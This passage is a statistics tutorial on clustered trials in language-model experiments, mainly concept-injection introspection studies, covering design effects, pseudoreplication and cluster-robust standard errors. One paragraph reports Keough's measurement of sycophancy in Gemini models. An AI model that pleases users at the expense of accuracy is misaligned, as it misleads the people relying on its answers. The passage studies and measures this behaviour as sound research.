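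The derivation still works if cluster i has mᵢ trials. Each trial in it has mᵢ − 1 partners, and adding these up over all clusters gives

design effect = 1 + ρ × [ (sum of mᵢ²) / (sum of mᵢ) − 1 ]

The fraction is an average cluster size in which large clusters count for more. If five vectors have 4 usable replies each and the other five have 36 each, the total is still 200 and the plain average is still 20, but the fraction is 6,560 / 200, or 32.8. With ρ = 0.647, the design effect is 21.6 and the effective sample size is 9, which is less than the number of vectors, 10.

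Anglin, following Kish, describes the plain average cluster size as a reasonable approximation, which it is if the sizes are similar. In one of Anglin's simulations, people contribute 30 texts on average with a standard deviation of 5, and the fraction is 30.8. In the example with 4 and 36 replies, however, the plain average would give a design effect of 13.3 instead of 21.6.

Analysis of variance needs a change as well. When we estimate the variance between clusters, we divide by

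m₀ = [ n − (sum of mᵢ²) / n ] / (k − 1)

instead of m, where n is the total number of trials. In the example, m₀ is 18.6.

A researcher can also average the ten vectors' rates, so that a vector with 4 replies counts as much as one with 36. This changes the estimand from the rate for an average trial to the rate for an average concept. The two rates differ if easily detected concepts tend to keep more of their replies.

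### A Wilson interval with the effective sample size

Any of the binomial intervals can account for the design effect by using the effective sample size in place of n. For the ten vectors, the Wilson formula with p = 0.42 and n = 15.0 gives an interval of 21.3% to 65.9%, more than three times as wide as before.

This is still slightly too narrow, because 1.96 is the right multiplier only if the standard error is well known, and here it depends on the spread of just ten rates. For such cases statisticians take a larger multiplier from the t distribution. It depends on the degrees of freedom, which here are the number of clusters minus one. For nine degrees of freedom the multiplier is 2.26. Anglin builds this into the sample size:

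adjusted effective sample size = 15.0 × (1.96 / 2.26)² = 11.3

The Wilson interval then runs from 19.1% to 69.0%. Anglin's simulations, which use people and texts in place of vectors and replies, support both adjustments.

### Zero false alarms

Concept-injection studies often report no false alarms in their control trials. Lindsey reported none in 100 trials, and Lederman and Mahowald saw none in 30 trials with Qwen and none in 50 with Llama.

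The Wald interval for 0 of 100 is 0% ± 0%. The bootstrap fails in the same way. It draws many samples from the observed outcomes, with replacement, and measures how much the rate varies between them. Every sample drawn from 100 zeros is all zeros, so the rate doesn't vary.

A perfect score caused this problem in Ferrara's study. None of the eight ordinary models could tell a real alteration from a sham, in which nothing changed. To check that the method could detect success, Ferrara trained a copy of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, to report alterations and tested it on 100 random directions not used in training. It was right on all 100 altered runs and all 100 shams, so the bootstrap interval shrank to a single point. Ferrara warns against treating this as proof that the instrument is error-free, and instead gives an upper limit of roughly 3% for the error rate.

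That limit comes from the rule of three. If the true rate is t, the probability of seeing no events in n independent trials is (1 − t)ⁿ. The upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%, because any higher rate would make a run of zeros even less likely:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.00. The upper limit is 3.0% for 100 trials, 5.8% for 50 and 9.5% for 30. These limits put all of the 5% risk of error on one side, since a rate can't be below zero. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval puts only half of that risk on the upper side, so its upper limit for 0 of 100 is 3.6%.

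The rule depends on which trials are independent. Ferrara's altered runs used 100 different directions, so 3% is a reasonable limit for new directions of the same kind. The shams had no direction, and the model always chose its most likely answer, so only shams with different prompts added information. Lederman and Mahowald varied the random seed in their controls, so their limits of 9.5% and 5.8% apply to how often a single prompt causes a false alarm.

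### A hundred control trials, ten wordings

Suppose a researcher writes ten versions of the prompt, runs ten control trials with each, and sees no false alarms. If the wording makes no difference, these are 100 independent trials and the upper limit is 3.0%. At the other extreme, each wording either always causes a false alarm or never does. Repeating a wording then adds no information, so the sample is effectively ten wordings, none of which causes false alarms. If a share t of all wordings causes false alarms, the probability that ten random wordings include none of them is (1 − t)¹⁰. This falls to 5% when t is 25.9%, so the upper limit is 25.9%.

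The data can't show which is closer to the truth, because when every outcome is zero, both mean squares are zero and the formula for ρ becomes 0/0. A value for ρ has to come from elsewhere, such as a similar experiment that did produce false alarms. If ρ were 0.2, the effective sample size would be 100 / 2.8, or 36, and the upper limit would be about 8%. Modelling the wordings' rates with a Beta distribution that has the same ρ gives a limit of 5.5%. The two limits differ because ρ alone doesn't determine how likely it is that every outcome is zero.

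There is good evidence that the prompt's wording affects false alarms. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* compares seven versions of the prompt on two models. There were no false alarms with the original version, with one that let the model talk about a concept of its choice if it noticed nothing, or with one that told it to be cautious. False alarms did occur with a version that hinted at what an injected thought is like, and with one that never mentioned injection and only asked whether the model noticed anything unusual.

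The trial number is the clearest case. Macar and colleagues computed their 0% false-alarm rate only on prompts numbered "Trial 1" to "Trial 10". Some numbers outside that range reliably cause false alarms, such as "Trial 30", which makes Gemma report apples. This is close to the always-or-never extreme, so extra samples under the numbers 1 to 10 could not have revealed these false alarms, and the 0% rate supports a claim only about those ten prompts. Even the 25.9% limit doesn't cover "Trial 30", because it assumes the numbers were chosen at random, and the researchers used the first ten.

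The strength of even that support depends on the number of control trials. The paper's appendix on injection trials doesn't say how many controls are behind the 0%. A later comparison of five models has 500 injection trials (50 concepts by ten trial numbers) and 10 control trials at each layer and strength. For 0 of 10, the rule of three puts the upper limit at 25.9%, whether or not the trials share anything.

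The apples may not be unique to Gemma. Lederman and Mahowald injected other concepts into two models, Qwen and Llama. When a model detected something but named the wrong concept, the most common wrong answer was "apple", which made up 75% of Qwen's wrong answers and 21% of Llama's. We might therefore expect a false alarm to be about apples when something in the prompt, rather than an injection, pushes a model towards saying yes.

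Larger sets of control trials do produce occasional false alarms. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) injects concepts while a model looks at a picture. In that study, Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in 3 of 972 trials without one. The Wilson interval is 0.1% to 0.9% if the trials are independent. But the paper also reports false alarms on pictures of concepts and none on a plain grey picture, so the number of different pictures matters as well as the number of trials.

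The same reasoning applies to zero detections. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama-3.1-405B*, a LessWrong post, reports 0 successes in 400 trials that tested two concept vectors, "love" and "all caps", at five strengths and one layer. If the trials are treated as independent, the success rate is below 0.7%. But if each vector either always works or never does, two failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 78% across all concepts. Lederman and Mahowald tested 821 concepts on the same model and found that it detected injections at every layer they tried. At layer 80, close to the post's layer 84, it named the right concept only 0.7% of the time. At that rate, even 400 independent trials would produce no successes about 6% of the time, and 400 trials on two vectors would do so more often.

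## How counting trials as independent creates false findings

An interval that is too narrow does most damage when a researcher compares two conditions, because chance differences between the clusters in each condition can pass for an effect. Suppose two prompts work equally well, so each of the vectors A to J gets the same number of detections with either one. A researcher who doesn't know this runs A, C, E, G and I with the first prompt and B, D, F, H and J with the second. The first prompt gets 49 detections in 100 trials and the second gets 35. The usual test for two percentages treats all 200 trials as independent and divides the difference by its standard error:

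z = (0.49 − 0.35) / √( 0.42 × 0.58 × (1/100 + 1/100) ) = 2.01

With independent trials and no real difference, z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 in 5% of experiments, so researchers call a result outside that range statistically significant. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large when there is no real one, is 0.045 here. The researcher wrongly reports that the first prompt works better.

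Of the 126 ways to divide the ten vectors into two groups of five, 84, or two thirds, give a significant difference, so this split was not especially unlucky. A valid test would treat each vector's detection rate as a single measurement and compare the five rates in one group with the five in the other. For the split above, that raises the standard error of the difference from 7 points to 27 and the p-value to 0.62.

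### Pseudoreplication

The ecologist Stuart Hurlbert named this mistake pseudoreplication in 1984. His definition, quoted in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010), covers studies that test for a treatment effect when the treatment was applied only once, even if many samples were taken, or when the "replicates are not statistically independent". For nested trials, pseudoreplication means treating trials from the same cluster as independent replicates when the claim is about clusters. The 20 replies for vector D are still valid replicates for a claim about vector D.

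Lazic illustrates the problem with two simulated rats from a population whose true average on some measure is 50. Each rat provides ten measurements. Treating all 20 measurements as independent gives a 95% interval of 32.9 to 40.2, which misses the true value. Averaging each rat's measurements first and analysing only the two averages gives an interval of −46.3 to 119.4. This interval is too wide to be useful because two rats provide very little information about the population.

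### The real error rate of a 5% test

The design effect determines how often such a test goes wrong. Suppose there is no real difference between two conditions, and let s be the standard error that ignores clustering. The test declares a significant result when the observed difference is larger than 1.96 × s. But clustering multiplies the variance by the design effect, so the difference really varies with a standard error of s × √(design effect). Measured in these larger standard errors, the threshold is only 1.96 / √(design effect), and chance differences cross it more often:

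real error rate = 2 × Φ( −1.96 / √(design effect) )

Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard errors from its centre, and the factor of 2 counts errors in both directions. The error rate is the intended 5% at a design effect of 1, 17% at 2, 38% at 5 and about 60% at 13, which is close to the design effect for the ten vectors.

The table gives the error rate for three values of the intraclass correlation ρ.

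| ρ | 5 trials per cluster | 20 trials per cluster | 100 trials per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7% | 16% | 42% |
| 0.20 | 14% | 37% | 67% |
| 0.65 | 30% | 59% | 81% |

The error rate rises from left to right in every row. When the analysis ignores clustering, running more trials on the same clusters makes a false finding more likely, even though it makes the study look more thorough. With unlimited trials the error rate approaches 100%, because two groups of concept vectors will always differ a little and the test will eventually detect the difference.

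The formula slightly underestimates the error rate when there are few clusters. *Better statistical reporting does not lead to statistical rigour* (Eleftheriou, Giachetti and colleagues, 2025) considers a typical mouse experiment with two groups, three animals per group, six cells per animal and a ρ of 0.5. It puts the real error rate at 33%, while the formula gives 29%. Three animals tend to vary less than the whole population, so the naive standard error is even smaller than the formula assumes.

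All of this holds when each cluster appears in only one condition. If every vector is tested with both prompts, ignoring the clusters can instead make the test too cautious.

### What audits of neuroscience found

Neuroscientists often record many cells from each of a few animals, much as interpretability researchers run many trials on each of a few concept vectors. Lazic checked the August 2008 issue of *Nature Neuroscience*. Of its 19 papers, 17 used statistical tests, but only three gave enough detail to show what they had counted as independent. Two of the three had pseudoreplicated. One compared normal and genetically altered mice using a test that treated 651 light-sensitive cells from only six mice as independent.

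Fourteen papers gave too little detail, and Lazic suspected the same error in five of them. The abstract reports the clear cases as 12% and the suspected cases as "a further 36%", but these percentages can't be added because the first is out of 17 papers and the second is out of 14. Together, the clear and suspected cases make up 7 of the 17 papers, or 41%. Lazic chose this journal issue because it illustrated the problem well, so the result is weak evidence about neuroscience as a whole.

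In a larger survey, *A solution to dependency*, Aarts and colleagues (2014) reviewed 314 papers from five well-known journals and found that 53% had taken several observations from the same animal, cell or other research object. According to Scientific American's *Statistical Flaw Punctuates Brain Research in Elite Journals*, none of those papers had corrected for this adequately. This does not by itself show that half of neuroscience was unreliable.

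But a paper can have nested data and avoid the error by averaging each animal's observations before the test. Yarkoni (2014), in *what exactly is it that 53% of neuroscience articles fail to do?*, asked Aarts how many papers had done that. Aarts replied that 44% of the papers with nested data had tested individual observations as if they were independent, with an average of at least five per animal. Another 7% had tested at the level of the animal, and most of the rest didn't report enough to tell. So at least 23% of all the papers (44% of 53%) pseudoreplicated, and the true share could be much higher. Among papers that reported the number of observations per cluster, the median was 13, and at that size even a ρ of 0.1 raises the error rate to 19%.

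Another audit, *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018), examined experiments that treat pregnant animals and measure the effects on their offspring. Regulators give clear guidance on what counts as a replicate in these studies. Siblings share a mother and her treatment, so they are not independent replicates. Starting from 200 randomly selected abstracts, the audit found that 22% of the studies had genuine replication, 46% had pseudoreplication, and 32% didn't give enough information to tell.

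Eleftheriou and colleagues examined 345 mouse studies of fragile X syndrome, a genetic disorder, and 300 mouse studies of neurological disorders from leading journals. More than half of each set had suspected pseudoreplication in at least one figure. They included only papers whose design made the error possible, so the share among all neuroscience papers would be lower.

They also compared papers from before and after 2012, when journals began to demand more statistical detail. The share of papers with adequate detail rose by 53 percentage points in the fragile X set and 56 in the other, but suspected pseudoreplication also rose, by 14 and 17 points. That rise may reflect better reporting rather than worse practice. Peter Kind, one of the survey's leaders, explains in The Transmitter's *Sounding the alarm on pseudoreplication* that the scorers gave papers the benefit of the doubt when details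 were missing, so better reporting made the error easier to catch. Still, the flagged papers included the information that exposed the error, and they passed peer review anyway.

Kind traces the project to about 15 years earlier, when the lab could not find the long, thin spines on nerve cells that every other group seemed to report in fragile X mice. The lab then found pseudoreplication in many of the papers on spines.

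### Correlations measured in language model data

Whether language model experiments have the same problem depends on how large ρ is, and some recent papers have measured it. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy, in eight of Google's Gemini models. Keough gave the models 350 prompts under three sets of instructions and collected 8,830 scored responses. Responses to the same prompt had a ρ of 0.171. Because each prompt had about 25 responses, even this small ρ produced a design effect of 5.15, so the 8,830 responses were worth about 1,716 independent ones. Keough's tests treated all 8,830 as independent, and Keough acknowledges that the paper's intervals are about 2.3 times too narrow.

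In *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) tested whether four models with web search would name a person when asked questions such as who the best estate agent in Warsaw is. Each model answered each of 120 prompts five times, for a total of 2,400 answers. With a ρ of 0.258, these were worth about 407 independent answers.

In both studies, a cluster mixes answers from different models, so differences between models count as variation within the prompt, which tends to lower ρ. When the same model repeats exactly the same task, its answers can be much more alike. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven models judge whether answers to reasoning questions agreed with a reference answer. Each model rated each answer ten times at a temperature of 0.7. On the half-correct, half-incorrect part of the benchmark, ρ was between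 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Even for the judge with the lowest correlation, 20 ratings would be equivalent to only 1.89.

This matters for any experiment in which a judge model grades the same reply several times. If the judge grades a reply wrongly, it will probably make the same mistake again, so agreement among its ratings is poor evidence that they are right. Zhang and Martinez tested a common statistical method that estimates a judge's error rates from repeated ratings, assuming the ratings are independent. They compared its 95% intervals for the rate at which judges accept wrong answers with the rate calculated from human labels. The intervals missed that rate in all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and question set. They were too narrow and in the wrong place, because the method counts agreement among a judge's ratings as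 evidence that the ratings are accurate.

### Five hundred concepts and 50,000 trials

Concept injection results also vary widely between clusters. The main Gemma experiment in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* ran 100 trials for each of 500 concepts, and the mean detection rate was 38.2%. Gemma detected 55 of the concepts, including garlic, thunderstorms and scorpions, at least 90% of the time. It never detected 63 others, which included both abstract concepts, such as irony and karma, and concrete ones, such as pillows and silk.

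If all 50,000 trials were independent, the margin of error on the 38.2% would be

naive margin = 1.96 × √( 0.382 × 0.618 / 50,000 ) = 0.4 points

This naive margin is only an illustration, and Macar and colleagues do not use it. As with the ten vectors, it is far too narrow for a claim about new concepts chosen in the same way. The margin for new concepts depends on how much the 500 detection rates vary, and we can calculate a lower bound on that margin from the published averages for two groups of concepts.

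Macar and colleagues divided the concepts at a detection rate of 32%. The 242 concepts at or above that rate averaged 66.1%, and the 258 below it averaged 8.8%. Suppose every concept had exactly the average rate of its group. The rates would then vary as little as the two averages allow:

standard deviation ≥ √( 0.484 × 0.516 ) × (66.1 − 8.8) = 28.6 points

margin for new concepts ≥ 1.96 × 28.6 / √500 = 2.5 points

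The shares of concepts in the two groups are 0.484 and 0.516. The bound does not appear in the paper but is calculated from its published averages. It is approximate because the group averages come from a different experiment in the paper and combine to 36.5% instead of 38.2%. A similar experiment in the appendix has group averages of 65.3% and 9.2%, which again give 2.5 points.

The real margin must be larger, since the rates also vary within each group. It can't be much larger than 3.5 points, because the rates all lie between 32% and 100% in the upper group and below 32% in the lower group. A table in the paper gives the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate as 38.2 ± 1.5. If the 1.5 is one standard error, the margin is 2.9 points, which fits this range.

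The correction matters little for the headline detection rate. The margin is still only 3 points because the experiment used 500 concepts. The 50,000 trials give at most as much information as about 1,400 independent ones, but that is enough to show that Gemma detects around 38% of such concepts.

Comparisons between groups of concepts are riskier. The lower bound implies a ρ of at least 0.35 and, with 100 trials per concept, a design effect of at least 35. If researchers drew two random sets of 25 concepts from the 500 and compared them treating every trial as independent, they would find a significant difference about three quarters of the time. A researcher who compared animal words with food words in this way would probably find a significant difference whether or not the category mattered.

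### When the conclusion survives

Correcting for clustering doesn't overturn every result. If two conditions have no clusters in common, a reader can check a published comparison by dividing its z by the square root of the design effect. To remain significant, a result needs an original z of at least 4.4 if the design effect is 5, and at least 7.1 if it is 13.

Correcting for clustering leaves one result in Żatuchin's study significant but not another. The models named a person in 35.4% of answers about estate agents but only 9.1% of answers about insurance brokers. The correction reduces z for this difference from 12.6 to 5.4, which is still far beyond the significance threshold. The study also compared nine English prompts with their translations into local languages. The models named a person in 36.7% of answers to the English prompts and 15.6% of answers to the translations. Treating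 the 360 answers as independent gives a p-value of 0.000007, but correcting for clustering raises it to 0.074. The language effect may still be real, since the models named a person more often in English in all three groups of prompt pairs, but nine pairs are too few to establish it.

The main conclusions of the Gemini audit still held. One was that sycophancy differed between the three generations of models and was worst in the middle one. Every generation had answered the same 350 prompts, so Keough could rank the generations within each prompt and test whether the rankings were consistent, which gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁵³. Keough advises readers to trust the estimates but to regard their stated precision as optimistic.

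Some data have little clustering to correct for. In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked four models to propose research ideas based on 200 small groups of related papers. A judge model then compared the proposals in pairs, with six comparisons per group and 1,200 in total. Calculating the uncertainty from the 200 groups instead of the 1,200 comparisons made the intervals 11% to 27% wider, equivalent to design effects of about 1.2 to 1.6. The ranking of the four models stayed the same in all 10,000 simulated repetitions of the study, and the original intervals for their scores would not overlap even if widened by 27%.

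A claim that something happens in at least some cases doesn't need the correction. A reader of Yarkoni's article objected that studies of monkeys routinely record many neurons from very few animals. Yarkoni replied that this is fine when the claim is that neurons work a certain way in at least some monkeys, but not when it is about monkeys in general. Similarly, Gemma detected 55 concepts at least 90% of the time and raised no false alarms on the same ten prompts. This is good evidence that Gemma can detect some injected concepts, even if it would fail on every new one.

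## Cluster-robust standard errors

Researchers compute a cluster-robust standard error from cluster totals, without the estimate of ρ that the design effect requires. The design effect also treats every pair of trials from the same cluster as equally correlated, while a cluster-robust standard error allows any pattern of correlation inside a cluster, as long as trials in different clusters are independent. This standard error measures uncertainty about concepts in general, so it doesn't suit a claim about vectors A to J alone.

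### From residuals to a standard error

A trial's residual is its outcome (1 for a detection, 0 for a miss) minus the overall average. With an average of 0.42, each detection has a residual of 0.58 and each miss has a residual of −0.42. The researcher adds up the residuals within each cluster. Vector A has 20 detections, so its total is 20 × 0.58 = 11.6. Vector E has 9 detections and 11 misses, which nearly cancel, so its total is only 5.22 − 4.62 = 0.6.

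| Concept vector | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual total | 11.6 | 10.6 | 9.6 | 3.6 | 0.6 | −4.4 | −6.4 | −8.4 | −8.4 | −8.4 | 0 |
| Squared | 134.56 | 112.36 | 92.16 | 12.96 | 0.36 | 19.36 | 40.96 | 70.56 | 70.56 | 70.56 | 624.4 |

The last step is to divide the sum of the squares by the square of the number of trials:

cluster-robust variance = (sum of squared residual totals) / n²

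Here that is 624.4 / 200², or 0.0156, and the square root is 0.125. The standard error is 12.5 points.

The order of the steps matters because detections and misses can offset each other when the researcher adds the residuals within each vector before squaring. If the trials were independent, the residuals would largely cancel, and the squared totals would sum to about 200 × 0.42 × 0.58, or 48.7. The actual sum is 12.8 times as large, close to the design effect of 13.3 calculated from ρ.

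The squared total of one cluster's residuals gives only a very rough estimate of how strongly the trials in that cluster are correlated. Cameron and Miller (2015) explain in *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference* that the method works because these rough estimates average out over many clusters. Its accuracy therefore depends on the number of clusters, and more trials per cluster don't help much.

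With only ten clusters, the cluster-robust standard error is slightly too small on average. The usual remedy is to multiply the variance by k / (k − 1), where k is the number of clusters (economists write this as G / (G − 1)). Here the factor is 10/9, which raises the standard error to 13.2 points. The t distribution with nine degrees of freedom gives a multiplier of 2.26, so the 95% interval runs from 12.2% to 71.8%.

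The 13.2 is the same figure that came from the spread of the ten rates, and this is no coincidence. When every cluster has m trials, a residual total is m times the difference between that cluster's rate and the average. The m cancels out, which leaves

corrected variance = (sum of squared differences between cluster rates and their average) / [k(k − 1)]

This is the ordinary formula for the standard error of an average, applied to ten rates instead of 200 trials. When the clusters are the same size, a researcher can therefore average the replies for each vector and treat the ten averages as the data.

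The estimate can also be suspiciously small. In the dataset where every vector had 8 or 9 detections, each vector's residuals sum to only −0.4 or 0.6, so the corrected standard error is 0.8 points, compared with 3.5 from the binomial formula. Cameron and Miller note that cluster-robust errors are occasionally smaller than ordinary ones, but usually not by much. When the gap is this large, it is safer to report the 3.5 and look for a mistake in the data.

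### Miller's formula and three benchmarks

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought this method to language model benchmarks in a form that looks different. Squaring a total multiplies each residual by itself and by every other residual in the cluster. For two trials with residuals a and b, (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab. Miller keeps the two kinds of product apart:

clustered variance = ordinary variance + (sum of products of different trials in the same cluster) / n²

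In the ten-concept data, the squared residuals sum to 48.7 and the cross terms to 575.7, for the earlier total of 624.4. The ordinary formula therefore leaves out 92% of the variance, because it omits the cross terms. (Miller's version of that formula divides by n − 1 where the derivation has n, which makes no practical difference.) The clustered standard error is close to the ordinary one when trials within a cluster are unrelated, since the cross terms are then close to zero. If the trials in a cluster always agree, each cluster counts as one observation.

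Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages. The last column of the table is calculated from Miller's ratios and the average cluster sizes, using the design-effect formula.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Questions per cluster | Clustered error / ordinary error | Implied ρ |
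|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 16.4 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems | 10 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 3.3 | 1.10 | 0.09 |

The standard error triples on DROP because DROP has both the largest clusters and the most similar answers within them. If RACE-H had either DROP's cluster size or DROP's ρ, but not both, its ratio would be about 1.5. The values of ρ are approximate because passages don't all have the same number of questions. Miller concludes that the intervals in the report on Meta's Llama 3 models are probably too narrow for reading-comprehension benchmarks, because they were computed without grouping questions by passage.

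### Which level to cluster on

When clusters are nested, as runs, videos and actors are in the world-model study described earlier, the researcher should compute the totals by actor, the highest level. An actor's squared total already includes the product of the residuals for any two trials from the same run or video, so runs and videos need no separate adjustment. Totals by video would leave out the products of residuals from different videos of the same actor.

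The general rule is to cluster at the highest level that the experiment sampled, meaning the highest level whose units represent a wider population in the claim. If an experiment has only one model, clustering by model would give a standard error of zero, because the residuals in that single cluster always sum to zero. The claim then has to be limited to that model.

MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, advise never clustering at a finer level than the one at which treatment was assigned. For example, if a researcher assigns each word only one of two prompts, all trials with that word belong in one cluster, even if those trials use several vectors extracted from the word.

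Clustering at a higher level can make the interval much wider. Suppose the ten vectors came from only five words, with two separately trained vectors per word (A and B from the first, C and D from the second, and so on). The five residual totals are 22.2, 13.2, −3.8, −14.8 and −16.8. The corrected standard error rises from 13.2 to 19.2 points, and with four degrees of freedom the multiplier rises to 2.78. The interval then runs from −11% to 95%, so five words are too few to settle the question.

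MacKinnon and colleagues warn that clustering too finely produces false positives, just as ignoring the clusters does. Clustering too coarsely makes intervals longer than necessary, and with few clusters it can also produce some false positives. They discuss two rules of thumb for choosing the level: use the coarsest feasible one, or use the one that gives the largest standard error. They consider the second safer when there are few clusters. Researchers can also choose the level with a statistical test, but the test sometimes misses real correlation, which leads to false positives. In an interpretability experiment, the researcher usually knows how the words, vectors and prompts arose, and that knowledge is a better guide than any of these rules.

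### Crossed concepts and prompts

When every concept runs with every prompt, neither grouping contains the other. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller published a solution in 2011, and others arrived at it independently. It uses the one-way formula three times:

two-way variance = variance by concept + variance by prompt − variance by combination

The first term covers all pairs of trials that share a concept, and the second covers all pairs that share a prompt. Pairs that share both are counted twice, so the third term, which treats each combination of concept and prompt as a cluster, removes the duplicates.

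To see it at work, suppose the 20 replies for each vector had come from four prompts, with five replies per prompt.

| Detections in 5 trials | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Prompt 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 23 |
| Prompt 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
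| Prompt 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

With the k / (k − 1) correction applied to each term, the variance is 0.0173 by concept, 0.0040 by prompt and 0.0047 by combination, which gives standard errors of 13.2, 6.3 and 6.9 points. Some researchers cluster on the combination alone, which Cameron and Miller single out as a mistake. It treats "bread" under Prompt 1 and "bread" under Prompt 2 as unrelated, and here it would give a standard error of 6.9 points.

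The full formula gives a variance of 0.0173 + 0.0040 − 0.0047 = 0.0166, or a standard error of 12.9 points. This is less than the 13.2 points for concepts alone, although uncertainty about prompts should have made it larger. Four prompts are too few for the formula, which Cameron and Miller recommend only when there are many clusters of both kinds. An analysis of variance, which separates the effects of concepts, prompts and their combinations, gives 14.4 points for the same table.

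The formula can give a negative variance, which has no real square root, so there is no standard error. For example, an experiment might have two concepts and two prompts, with ten replies for each combination. Suppose the model always detects the first concept under the first prompt and the second concept under the second prompt, and never detects either under the other prompt. Each concept and each prompt then has a detection rate of exactly 50%, so the first two terms are zero. The third term, which is subtracted, is 0.0625, so the estimated variance is −0.0625 before any correction.

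Some software replaces negative values with zero. That can be reasonable in a regression with many coefficients, but for a single detection rate it produces a standard error of zero. MacKinnon and colleagues mention another remedy, dropping the subtracted term, which is valid in large samples under some assumptions. For the table above, this gives 14.6 points, close to the analysis of variance estimate. It doesn't help in the two-by-two example, where the remaining terms are both zero. Clustering on the four combinations gives 29 points there, but a proper fix requires more concepts and more prompts.

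### Why few clusters make the error too small

The estimator measures residuals from the sample average, which each cluster pulls towards itself. The residual totals are therefore smaller than they would be if we could measure from the true rate. With two equal clusters, the average lies halfway between them and the uncorrected variance is half of what it should be. With k equal clusters, the uncorrected variance is (k − 1) / k of the right value, so the standard correction multiplies it by k / (k − 1).

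Even then, 1.96 is too small a multiplier when there are few clusters. Cameron and Miller report simulations in which there was no real effect and tests at the 5% level used 1.96 as their threshold.

| Clusters | False positives, standard estimator | False positives, jackknife estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| 20 | 8.1% | 7.0% |
| 10 | 11.8% | 9.2% |
| 5 | 20.8% | 13.8% |

Using the t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom lowers these rates. The interval for a plain average is then exact if the clusters are equal in size and their rates are normally distributed. The ten detection rates bunch at 0% and 100%, so the interval of 12.2% to 71.8% is approximate.

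### Unequal clusters, CR2 and the jackknife

The k / (k − 1) correction treats all clusters alike, although a large cluster pulls the average further towards itself than a small one does. Two alternatives take this into account. For a plain average, let w be a cluster's share of all trials. CR2 divides each squared total by 1 − w before summing. The jackknife, also known as CR3 or CV3, divides by (1 − w)² and multiplies the sum by (k − 1) / k. There is a more intuitive way to compute the jackknife, which is to leave out each cluster in turn and see how far the average moves:

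jackknife variance = (k − 1) / k × sum of (average without the cluster − full average)²

If the clusters are the same size, all three corrections give the same standard error, 13.2 points for the ten vectors. Suppose the researcher had instead collected 200 replies for vector A, all detections, and 20 for each of the others. Vector A would then supply more than half of the 380 trials, and the average would rise from 42% to 69%. The standard estimator would give 18.8 points, CR2 24.7 and the jackknife 33.1. Most of the jackknife figure comes from A, because the average falls to 36% without it.

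We can check these standard errors against the spread of the original ten rates, which have a standard deviation of 41.6 points. An average that gives A 53% of the weight and each other vector 5% should have a standard error of about 23 points. In this example, the standard estimator is too low, CR2 is close and the jackknife is too high. If the claim is about the average concept, it is best to average the ten rates equally, which again gives an estimate of 42%, with a standard error of 13.2 points.

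Unequal clusters also make the t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom too optimistic. Satterthwaite's method, which Bell and McCaffrey adapted to clustered data, calculates the degrees of freedom from how much the estimated variance itself would vary between samples:

degrees of freedom = 2 × (true variance)² / (variance of the estimated variance)

The researcher doesn't know either quantity and has to assume a correlation within clusters. For the ten equal vectors, there are 9 degrees of freedom whatever the assumption. With 200 replies for A, there are 3.0 if we assume independent trials and about 1.3 if we assume a ρ of 0.65. At 3 degrees of freedom the multiplier is already 3.18, and the interval extends beyond 100%. Cameron and Miller describe simulations with five and ten clusters in which CR2 with Satterthwaite degrees of freedom gave the rejection rate closest to the intended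 5%.

### One concept against nine

The estimator can badly understate the standard error when one side of a comparison has very few clusters. Suppose A is the only food among the ten words, and a researcher compares its detection rate of 100% with the 36% for the other nine. A's residuals are now measured from A's own average, so they sum to zero and add nothing to the standard error. The cluster-robust standard error of the 64-point difference is 12.8 points, so the difference appears to be about five standard errors from zero.

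But we can't estimate how much foods vary from only one food. If foods vary as much as the other nine words do, the standard error is 41 points and the p-value is 0.15. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that in this situation the standard estimator can easily be too small by a factor of five or more. Adding words that aren't foods doesn't help, and the jackknife helps only partly when there are two or three foods. With a single food, the jackknife can't be computed, because leaving out A leaves no food to compare with the other words.

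### How many clusters are enough

Cameron and Miller put the threshold for "few" clusters somewhere between 20 and 50 if the clusters are of equal size, and higher if the sizes differ. They advise at least correcting the variance and using the t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom for k clusters. In one of their simulations, the false positive rate was about 12% with ten clusters of equal size and 18% when half the clusters had 10 observations and half had 50.

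MacKinnon and colleagues reject any fixed minimum number of clusters, because 20 can be enough for the standard estimator in favourable cases and 200 are too few in unfavourable ones. In their extreme example, a single cluster contains half the sample, and the false-positive rate approaches 50% with 201 clusters. Such imbalance occurs in real data, since researchers often group companies by state and about half of all US corporations are registered in Delaware. *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (2023) derives a condition on cluster sizes that the conventional method requires, and finds that 77% of the empirical articles published in two leading economics journals in 2020 and 2021 failed it.

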